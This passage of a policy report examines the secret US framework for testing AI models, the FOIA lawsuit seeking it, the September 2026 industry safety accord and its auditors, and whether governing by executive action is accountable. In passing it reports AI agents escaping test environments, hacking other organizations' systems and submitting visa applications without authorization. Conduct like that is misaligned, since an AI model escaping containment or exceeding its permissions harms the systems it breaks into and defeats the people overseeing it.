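Keeping the framework from Congress is harder to justify than keeping it from the public. Under its own terms, FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees regularly handle far more sensitive secrets. But the Democrats who requested the framework were in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own.

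### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent the same FOIA request to four agencies: ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS) and the Treasury. It asked each for three kinds of records about both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws:

- the complete text or terms
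- records identifying the companies that were taking part or under consideration
- records identifying the legal authority

According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the procedures and terms, which it believed were unclassified, but not for the classified benchmarks or threshold. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, was not among the four agencies.

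FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to answer. A requester with an urgent need can ask for faster treatment, and the agency then has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days, and OSTP told the group to deliver its request another way, which the group did on August 25.

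On September 1 the group sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order to prevent harm while a case is pending. Its proposed order would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over all non-exempt records by September 30, according to Protect Democracy (2026).

The group said the records would soon lose much of their value. A law that protects companies when they share information about hacking threats was due to expire on September 30. GOLD EAGLE depended on that law, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew it without knowing how the clearinghouse worked. Companies were also releasing new models every few weeks, each after a review that outsiders could not examine. The complaint contrasted this secrecy with the response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.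 Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and independent evaluators had published their own analysis.

Allen (2026) adds a more political reason in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the group's website. Allen writes that the administration should not have the public's blind trust because it has retaliated against AI companies before.

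The argument for speed was reasonable. The memorandum cites earlier cases in which judges in Washington ordered agencies to hurry, including one over warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on it. It also acknowledges that such injunctions are uncommon. Winning one would only have gotten the group a faster answer, which could still have been a refusal.

### The September records

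The government produced the first records within two weeks of the lawsuit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reported on September 15 that it had produced 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). He got them from Protect Democracy, which also posted them online in a file whose name identifies them as OSTP's first batch.

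Gray boxes cover nearly all of the text. Marcus found that the pages showed almost nothing except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Also on September 15, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items, according to Bot Mutiny:

- the text of the framework
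- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- the documents identifying trusted partners under the framework
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The new list dropped the question of which AI developers were taking part. It still covered the most important questions, and it greatly reduced what the agencies had to search for.

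The Information later reported that the administration had withheld key documents "despite an agreement" it made with the group in September. The agreement probably covered what the agencies would search for and when they would respond. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected to agree on "a production schedule" soon. If that was all the government agreed to, it could withhold every page without violating the agreement. The agreement also seems to be why the judge did not have to rule on the injunction.

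### The October 30 letter

On October 30, ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full, saying it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list of the withheld records with the reason for withholding each one. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case about a law professor's request for government personnel reports. The appeals court in Washington saw that FOIA lawsuits favored the government, because only the government knew what was in the records. A requester can't argue that a document falls outside an exemption without knowing what kind of document it is. The court therefore required agencies to itemize what they withhold and match each item to an exemption. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had already asked for such an index.

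The government's index has three groups of records, according to Bot Mutiny, which has published the most detailed account of it:

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

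The index lists the framework's title, date and length, which the government does not seem to have disclosed before. At seven pages, the framework is short for a document that has to cover eligibility, confidentiality, security and the choice of partners, so it may leave a lot to be decided later.

The draft order, an early version of Order 14409, includes ONCD's discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The government cited the draft as the record that covers the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, which is surprising because the draft predates both. The four agencies may not have written a later explanation of their authority, or one may exist in an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as the Justice Department. A purely voluntary framework needs little legal authority, since any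 agency can invite a company to talk, but the government would need more if it were deciding which customers a company may serve.

The emails identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's description of the index. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. This supports press reports that companies proposed partners and officials approved them, and it is in tension with the White House's claim that companies alone decide on releases. The earliest record dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework was ready. The Commerce letter could be the June 26 letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to listed organizations.

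No record in the index matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Either the agencies did not give companies written terms or the search missed them.

### Drafts, legal advice and working law

Exemption 5 protects memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD relied on three privileges that the exemption includes. The deliberative process privilege covers advice and drafts that come before a decision. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege covers what the president and close advisers write to each other, or receive from others, when making decisions.

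These privileges fit the draft order well because it came before the president's decision and contains advice from government lawyers, who might be less frank if they expected their comments to become public. The government has a stronger case for withholding a draft than it had in 2014, when the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a finished opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, partly because the FBI, which had received the advice, had not adopted it as its own policy.

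The framework is different because it is a finished policy. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court considered memos in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to bring cases against employers and unions. It ruled that the board had to disclose memos that closed a case, because they were final decisions and part of the agency's "working law". The board could withhold memos that told an office to go ahead, because those only began a case that someone else would decide. The Court wanted to protect the discussion that leads to a policy without letting agencies keep the policy itself secret.

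The framework looks like working law because it describes how agencies will decide which models to review, what they will do with those models and who else may use them. FOIA requires agencies to make adopted policy statements available without waiting for a request, unless an exemption applies.

The framework guides what officials do, and an agency's working law includes policies that don't bind the public, so the framework can be working law even if the government argues that it is voluntary and therefore not law. The government could also argue that the text was still changing, since Forlini described what companies saw on August 4 as the "current draft" and another White House official said in September that work with industry on implementation was continuing. That would be hard to reconcile with the statement that the framework "was complete". The prospect of later changes doesn't make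 the current version a draft, because agencies eventually revise most policies.

Another, simpler objection is that Exemption 5 covers only communications inside the government, and the White House showed the framework to companies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Indian tribes to the Interior Department as internal, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves. AI companies have at least as great a stake in how the government will test their models. The government did not claim Exemption 5 for its emails to companies, and the same reasoning should apply to the framework it showed them.

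That leaves the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. The closest ruling is *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State*, from 2013. President Obama had signed a directive on global development and sent it to agencies across the government, but the administration released only a fact sheet to the public. Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the State Department to disclose the directive. She found that it did not reveal the president's private deliberations and that officials well beyond his close advisers had received it to carry it out. She warned that the government's position would allow "secret law".

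Protect Democracy could make much the same argument. If the privilege doesn't cover a directive that the president signed himself, it's hard to see why it would cover a framework that agencies wrote on his instructions. In another case, *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the Department of Homeland Security used the privilege to withhold an entire report that Trump's 2017 travel-ban order had required. But a report that informs the president is closer to private advice than procedures for outside companies are.

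The Huvelle ruling does not guarantee that Protect Democracy will win. Other judges on the same court don't have to follow it. Obama had also discussed the substance of his directive in public, and nobody claimed that the directive was classified, whereas the government claims that the framework is.

### Is the framework classified?

Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold information that is properly classified under an executive order, mainly Executive Order 13526 from 2009. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that the information must meet the order's criteria and that officials must have classified it properly. An official with the right authority must decide to classify it, the information must belong to a listed category, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

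The White House official's August remark about not broadcasting unclassified documents clearly weakens this claim. The government can reply that an anonymous remark to a reporter does not settle a document's legal status, and courts would probably agree. The government may also have classified the framework after the remark. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after someone requests it under FOIA, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

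The government also did not treat the framework much like a classified document, which people normally need a security clearance to read. Some employees of AI companies have clearances, but it would be surprising if everyone at the August 4 meeting did, or everyone who had marked up the earlier draft. The ban on photographs shows only that the White House wanted to prevent leaks.

The reason ONCD gave in its letter was that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." That wording doesn't match any of the order's three classification levels, which refer to "damage" (confidential), "serious damage" (secret) and "exceptionally grave damage" (top secret). The mismatch may only be careless drafting, but a judge will want to know who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

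The government's best argument is that some of the seven pages describe the classified threshold, or describe how the government guards unreleased models, which a thief would find very useful. Even then, FOIA requires the agencies to black out those passages and release the rest. A sentence telling companies which office to contact, for example, seems very unlikely to damage national security. Officials have to mark which portions of a classified document are classified, so the redactions should take minutes.

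Exemption 1 is more plausible for the emails, because a full list of partners would show foreign spies where to try to steal a model, even if each name is harmless alone. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation for this kind of reason. The argument weakens once the model is on general sale, although some versions, such as Mythos 5, may stay restricted.

The *Sears* rule doesn't help here because it limits Exemption 5, not Exemption 1. A properly classified policy can stay secret even if agencies apply it every day.

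### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows an agency to keep particular information secret. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same law that supports GOLD EAGLE. The act requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others have shared with the federal government under its terms. An indicator could be a description of a software flaw or an internet address that attackers use, and a defensive measure could be a filter that blocks known malware.

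It is unclear whether the act was still in force on October 30. Congress enacted it for ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress restored it about six weeks later and then extended it to September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a temporary spending bill that would extend it to December 11, and Protect Democracy expected the House to pass the bill in early September.

A lapse at the end of September probably would not expose the records in this case. The act's expiration clause preserves its protections for information the government obtained while the act was in force, and every record in the index dates from September 17 or earlier.

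The claim's main weakness is that the records don't seem to be what the act protects. Officials wrote the framework themselves, so it isn't a threat indicator that a company shared with them, and neither is a list of customers. The government may be reading the act to cover anything connected with cybersecurity cooperation, but courts have rejected similar arguments. The Federation of American Scientists describes a case in which the CIA tried to use a law protecting certain facts about its personnel to withhold much more. Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the agency could withhold only the categories listed in that law.

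By the same reasoning, the 2015 act might protect a sentence in an email about an unfixed flaw that a company had reported, but it would not protect the whole framework or 46 pages of correspondence about partners.

### The customer lists

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Customer lists are a standard example of what businesses keep private. A rival could use OpenAI's list to approach its best customers, so this is the government's strongest claim about the emails.

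It still doesn't cover everything in them. If a bank has announced that it has early access to a model, its name is no longer confidential. The government's own decisions, such as which proposed partners it approved, are not information it got from a company, although it may be hard to reveal them without revealing the names. The 46 pages of letters and emails presumably contain more than names. The public would learn a lot about the process from any conditions officials attached to the access, or from knowing which office approved it, and neither would identify any customer.

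Since 2016, FOIA has also allowed agencies to withhold an exempt record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. That should make it harder to withhold a routine sentence because it is next to a sensitive one.

### How the case could end

The government has to prove that its exemptions apply. The judge can read the records in private before deciding, which would be easy because there are only 60 pages. Judges tend to defer to detailed statements from officials about national security, so Protect Democracy may not win a full victory.

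The draft order and most of the partners' names will probably stay secret. The framework is the record the group has the best chance of getting, at least in redacted form. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its November 6 article, and there is no sign of a ruling or a release of the framework since.

Even if Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, officials won't have to explain the records they release or write down rules they have been applying informally, because FOIA only gives access to existing records. If the White House revised the framework the week after releasing it, Protect Democracy might have to request the new version.

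### What the government could publish

The administration could publish much of this information without waiting for a court. It has real concerns about misuse, but they apply much more to a working attack method than to a list of the steps in a review. According to Gizmodo, the reported pause in CAISI's public reports came amid growing worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

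Officials could publish a short summary of most parts of the testing system without revealing anything sensitive. The public would have to trust them to write it honestly, but would at least know what they claimed to be doing, and companies and members of Congress who had seen more could object if it was wrong. The exact threshold and the test questions are the clearest examples of what should stay secret.

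| What could be published | Strongest reason for secrecy | Would a summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government lawyers need to give frank advice | Yes. Officials could name the laws they rely on without releasing any advice |
| Procedure | Details could help someone steal a model while the government has it | Yes. The steps, deadlines and responsible offices don't reveal where or how the government guards models |
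| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it, and rivals would learn which hacking skills worry the NSA | Partly. Officials could describe the kind of attack that matters, but not the exact score |
| Covered models | Naming an unreleased model reveals a company's plans and gives thieves a target | Yes, if officials wait until the company has announced the model |
| Results | Attackers could learn what a model does best and how to get past its safeguards | Mostly. General scores after launch are fairly safe, but unfixed weaknesses and methods are not |
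| Partner criteria | Applicants could tailor their claims to fit | Yes. Officials can check the claims, and the criteria don't reveal partners' names |
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them, which would ruin the test | No. Officials could publish only the general subjects and retired examples that give attackers no help |

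## The September 2026 accord with AI companies and the outside auditors it promises

Unlike the August framework, the accord of September 29, 2026 is public. President Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media site, the day he and six companies signed it. The companies promised to monitor their own models and to bring in outside auditors, and the accord gives federal testers no role.

### What the companies promised

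The document's title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. One of its two pages holds the signatures of Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead.)

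The companies were under pressure after a summer in which AI agents had got out of test environments and, in some cases, into other organizations' systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from breaking into other systems
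- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord covers more than hacking ability, which is all that Order 14409's classified benchmark measures. It also applies throughout training, whereas the order's review comes shortly before release.

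The accord is also vague. It doesn't define "robust" controls or set a level of risk at which a company should stop training a model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the steps are ones the companies already take or had already promised. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

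The accord and CAISI's testing program do not cover all the same companies. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models but has not signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies that had CAISI agreements in May.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted this as Sacks declaring the job done. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start", although Zuckerberg has not joined Amodei's calls to slow AI development.

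In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Trump arguing that companies should police themselves because their models are so complex that outsiders have great difficulty getting into them. The accord relies on outside auditors, so this is an odd argument for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump appointed to run the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries,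 and Sacks among the other members.

The task force has to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It has 120 days from October 15, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, so the report should be ready by about February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

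Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

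The same week, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning is much sterner than the accord, which doesn't mention reporting incidents to the government. But it is unclear which incidents a company must report, how quickly, or what the task force would do if a company didn't report one. The leaders issued the warning before Michael had built the reporting system.

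### Can the public follow the task force's work?

The White House does not appear to have published the charter. It gave the announcement of the October meeting to the news site Semafor first, and it described a December meeting with the companies in a post on X. Both meetings seem to have been private. No one has publicly committed to releasing the February report or the companies' incident reports.

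The main open-meeting law for bodies like this is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It generally requires committees that advise the president or an agency to announce their meetings in advance, hold them in public, keep minutes and make their documents available. But it does not cover committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, so it probably does not cover the Super Intelligence Force.

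Sacks's participation could trigger the act, because he may no longer have a permanent government job. But in a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that outsiders can take part in an official committee without triggering the act if they have no vote or veto. Anyone suing to open the meetings would have to show that Sacks has a vote or veto, which is hard to do without the charter. The act also lets the director of national intelligence exempt committees that his office sets up or uses, if he decides national security requires it.

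The other federal open-meeting law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, applies to agencies run by several commissioners, such as the FTC, and not to a task force that only advises the president.

The science council is different because it includes people from outside the government, and administrations have run it under the 1972 act. It should therefore discuss its risk study at least partly in public. It can still close sessions on classified matters, and its subgroups can prepare drafts in private. The public may learn more from the council's study than from the task force that asked for it.

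### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when Clayton and his vice chairs met representatives of the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments that the White House published that evening:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
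| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This is partly true because a promise with a date is easier to check than one without. But only one of the five commitments, the roadmap, clearly has to be public. A company could hire an auditor without publicly naming it, and companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

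Companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by engaging an auditor on December 30 to start work the following summer, so the board committees may meet in January with no audit to read.

### What is known about the auditors

Under the White House's statement, each company hires its own auditor, and there is no sign that the government must approve the choice or will keep a list of qualified firms. Nobody seems to have said outright who pays, but companies normally pay the auditors they hire. It is unclear whether the board committee or the company's managers choose the auditor. Managers seem more likely, because the auditor is due a month before the committee needs to meet.

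The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but no public source defines the term. It might exclude a firm that the AI company partly owns but allow one that also sells the company consulting services or helped design the controls under audit.

No source specifies what auditors may see. To judge whether controls work, an auditor would probably need records of past incidents, logs from the monitoring systems, and interviews with the staff who run them. It might also need to use unreleased models. The accord guarantees none of this, so access will depend on each company's contract with its auditor.

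Zuckerberg said the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). No public account mentions giving the findings to the Super Intelligence Force, CAISI or the public. The task force could ask for them, but a company seems free to refuse.

A missed deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. However, the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. A company that advertised an independent audit and never had one could face a similar case. Missing a deadline by a few weeks would be much harder to present as deception, and the FTC would be unlikely to try.

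Auditing can work even when companies pay their own auditors, as companies listed on the stock market do. But after the Enron scandal, Congress set rules for those companies' auditors. Independent directors must hire them, they can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a separate board inspects their work. Investors can also read the auditor's opinion. The accord has none of these protections so far, though some bills in Congress would give outside verifiers of AI companies a legal basis.

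### How the audits compare with government tests

The accord's auditor checks whether a company's controls work, while CAISI and the NSA measure what a model can do. For example, an auditor might confirm that an alarm goes off when an agent leaves its test environment without learning whether the agent could break into a bank. Government testers might find that it could, but still not know whether anyone at the company would notice.

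| | Audit under the accord | CAISI evaluation | Review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A firm the company hires | Commerce Department staff, with help from other agencies | The NSA and other agencies |
| What it covers | Whether safety controls work | A model's abilities and safeguards | Hacking ability |
| Access | Unspecified | What the company agrees to provide, often including versions with fewer safeguards | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
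| Who gets the findings | The company's board committee | The developer; no announced rule on which officials do | Government officials, who may share them with developers |
| Publication | None promised | None for unreleased American models since 2024, as far as is known | None required, and the benchmark is classified |

Government testers are more independent of the companies because they don't need to win the next contract. An auditor that fails a client may lose it to a more lenient competitor, particularly when nobody outside the company reads the report. Federal testers have other pressures, because they work for an administration that wants American companies to beat China's, and the NSA wants to use these models itself. Having both checks would be useful because a company's auditor and a federal agency are unlikely to be biased in the same way.

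An auditor could get better access than the government does. CAISI and the NSA mostly get to use a model for a limited time. An auditor with a good contract could follow a company's work all year, including the training and internal testing that happen before federal testers arrive. But a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could write a narrow contract, and outsiders would have no way of knowing it had done so.

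Neither system tells the public much, but the companies have a weaker excuse than the government because an audit of controls needn't contain classified material. A company could publish the auditor's name, questions and overall conclusion, along with the number of problems still unfixed, without telling attackers how to get past a safeguard.

### The case for self-regulation

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and other groups take part. He thinks many people have overlooked the companies' agreement to meet and set standards. He expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes rules for its own industry. The task force would advise the organization and consider whether overseeing it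 required new legal powers.

Nguyen's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw when he was at the SEC. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board, whose public-interest directors can keep a few big firms from taking control.

Six AI companies would run the body, and Nguyen warns that nobody will trust them if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He expects that, left to themselves, they would measure only whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal data.

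Nguyen therefore proposes that a national laboratory or a federally funded research center help decide what to measure, and that civil society groups nominate an organization to speak for the public. Banks and hospitals that use AI, government labs and public-interest groups would become advisory members. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or appeal to an official chosen by the task force. Allies such as UK AISI would also have a forum for comments.

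This is a sensible plan for setting standards, because the companies know their own systems best and a private body can revise a standard faster than an agency can revise a rule. But the accord lacks the legal backing that FINRA has, so an AI company that disliked its industry body's standards could leave. By law, firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC can review FINRA's rules and penalties.

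### The objection that nothing happens to a company that fails

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". But his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer.

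The lack of penalties would matter less if companies reliably acted on warnings about their own models. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the board committee hears directly from the internal teams and the auditors, so managers can't easily bury a warning. This is an improvement if the committee's members are independent and understand what they read. But directors also have a duty to the company, which may lose customers to a rival if it delays a launch.

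The administration does have ways to pressure companies. In June it used an export-control letter to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and a company might reasonably worry about what would happen if it ignored a deadline it had agreed to with Clayton. The accord is therefore somewhat less voluntary than it looks, but nobody outside the government can tell which failures would bring a response.

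If an auditor found that a company's alarms did not work, the board committee would be expected to make sure they were fixed. Meanwhile, the company could keep training and releasing models, and its customers and the government might not find out about the problem.

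## Whether testing by executive action alone is accountable to the public

Officials are accountable when the public can find out what they decided, contest it and vote out whoever is responsible. The August framework does not meet the first condition because almost nobody outside the government and a few companies can read it. Critics make five complaints about running the system without a statute. A new law would fix some of these problems, but others could easily remain.

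### The next president can end it

Order 14409 could end as abruptly as Biden's order did. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, writes that such orders are "easily canceled with a signature." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, both advocate stronger rules. On the day Trump signed Order 14409, they asked Congress to make government review mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

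David Sacks, who no longer had a White House job, nearly stopped the order by phoning Trump on the morning of the planned May signing. An official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) said Sacks "derailed it." The two law professors conclude that while the administration makes policy this way, any stability will have to come from Congress.

The best defense of relying on executive action is that voluntary rules can become established. CAISI's agreements with companies survived a change of president. Liu describes an older example, in which President Obama ordered NIST in 2013 to write a cybersecurity framework, which it published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies to match the framework. In 2017 President Trump gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were using it, and those that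 did badly risked their technology budgets. Ohio and several other states later gave companies that follow such standards a defense in data-breach lawsuits.

However, this worked because the White House controls the budgets of federal agencies. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. Obama also proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights for private companies, but no one in Congress sponsored it. Liu suggests using federal contracts to put similar pressure on AI developers. That would help, but Anthropic risked its Pentagon business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so contracts won't persuade every company.

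A statute can also lapse, as the 2015 cybersecurity law behind GOLD EAGLE did in 2025. But a president who wants to end a permanent statute has to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### The legal basis is unclear

Order 14409 cites Trump's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" but no particular statute. Orders often begin this way, but Biden's order also cited the Defense Production Act. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) objects that the government has not identified a statutory basis for either the review framework or GOLD EAGLE. It adds that the 2015 law protects companies that share information but does not authorize agencies to run a clearinghouse. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August also asked which legal powers it intended to use to restrict models, according to the Office of Senator Schiff.

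The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts still rely on, in which he sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

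- **Congress has authorized the action**, either expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
- **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the answer may depend more on circumstances than on legal theory.
- **Congress is opposed**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb," and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

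Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws for handling such disputes and had declined to include a general power to seize property.

CAISI's testing appears lawful under this scheme. NIST has long had statutory authority to work with industry on measurement and standards, and Congress funded CAISI for 2026, which at least implies approval. The NSA's reviews are probably lawful too, as long as companies can refuse them.

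Commerce claimed authority from Congress under the Export Control Reform Act for its June directive against Anthropic. But if using a chatbot is not an export, as the Harvard Law Review essay suggests, the government compelled a company to act without a statute that covered the case. The reported approvals of companies' partner lists would have a similar problem if officials can veto a customer.

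Defenders of executive action can argue that the government needs no special permission to ask for something, which answers the complaint about testing but not the one about directives. They can also argue that a president must be able to act when a model is dangerous and Congress is slow. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, largely agrees with this second argument. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

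### The public can't comment, and courts can do little

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules, and it lets people harmed by an agency's action sue. A court can strike down the action if it was arbitrary, exceeded the agency's legal powers or skipped a required procedure.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's criteria will not go through the usual public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act may not require it, because the act exempts military functions and general statements of policy from the comment process, and officials could plausibly claim both exemptions. The president is not an "agency" under the act, so people can use it to challenge what agencies do under Order 14409, but not the order itself.

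A lawsuit under the act usually has to challenge a "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision settles someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences.

If the NSA's director found that Heron, the imaginary model from an earlier section, was a covered frontier model, that decision would be complete. But Heron's developer could legally ignore it, so a judge would probably dismiss a lawsuit over it. Section 5(c) of the order denies anyone new enforceable rights, so the developer couldn't sue under the order itself either. The voluntary design protects companies from a licensing system, but it also makes the government's decisions about them hard to challenge.

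The best reply is that courts can treat a government action as final even when the government says it isn't, as one did in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no authority to order this and argued that the post was therefore not a final action. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because the secretary himself had issued the ban, it took effect immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who disobeyed. By the same reasoning, a phone call from a cabinet secretary might count as final if it left a company no real choice.

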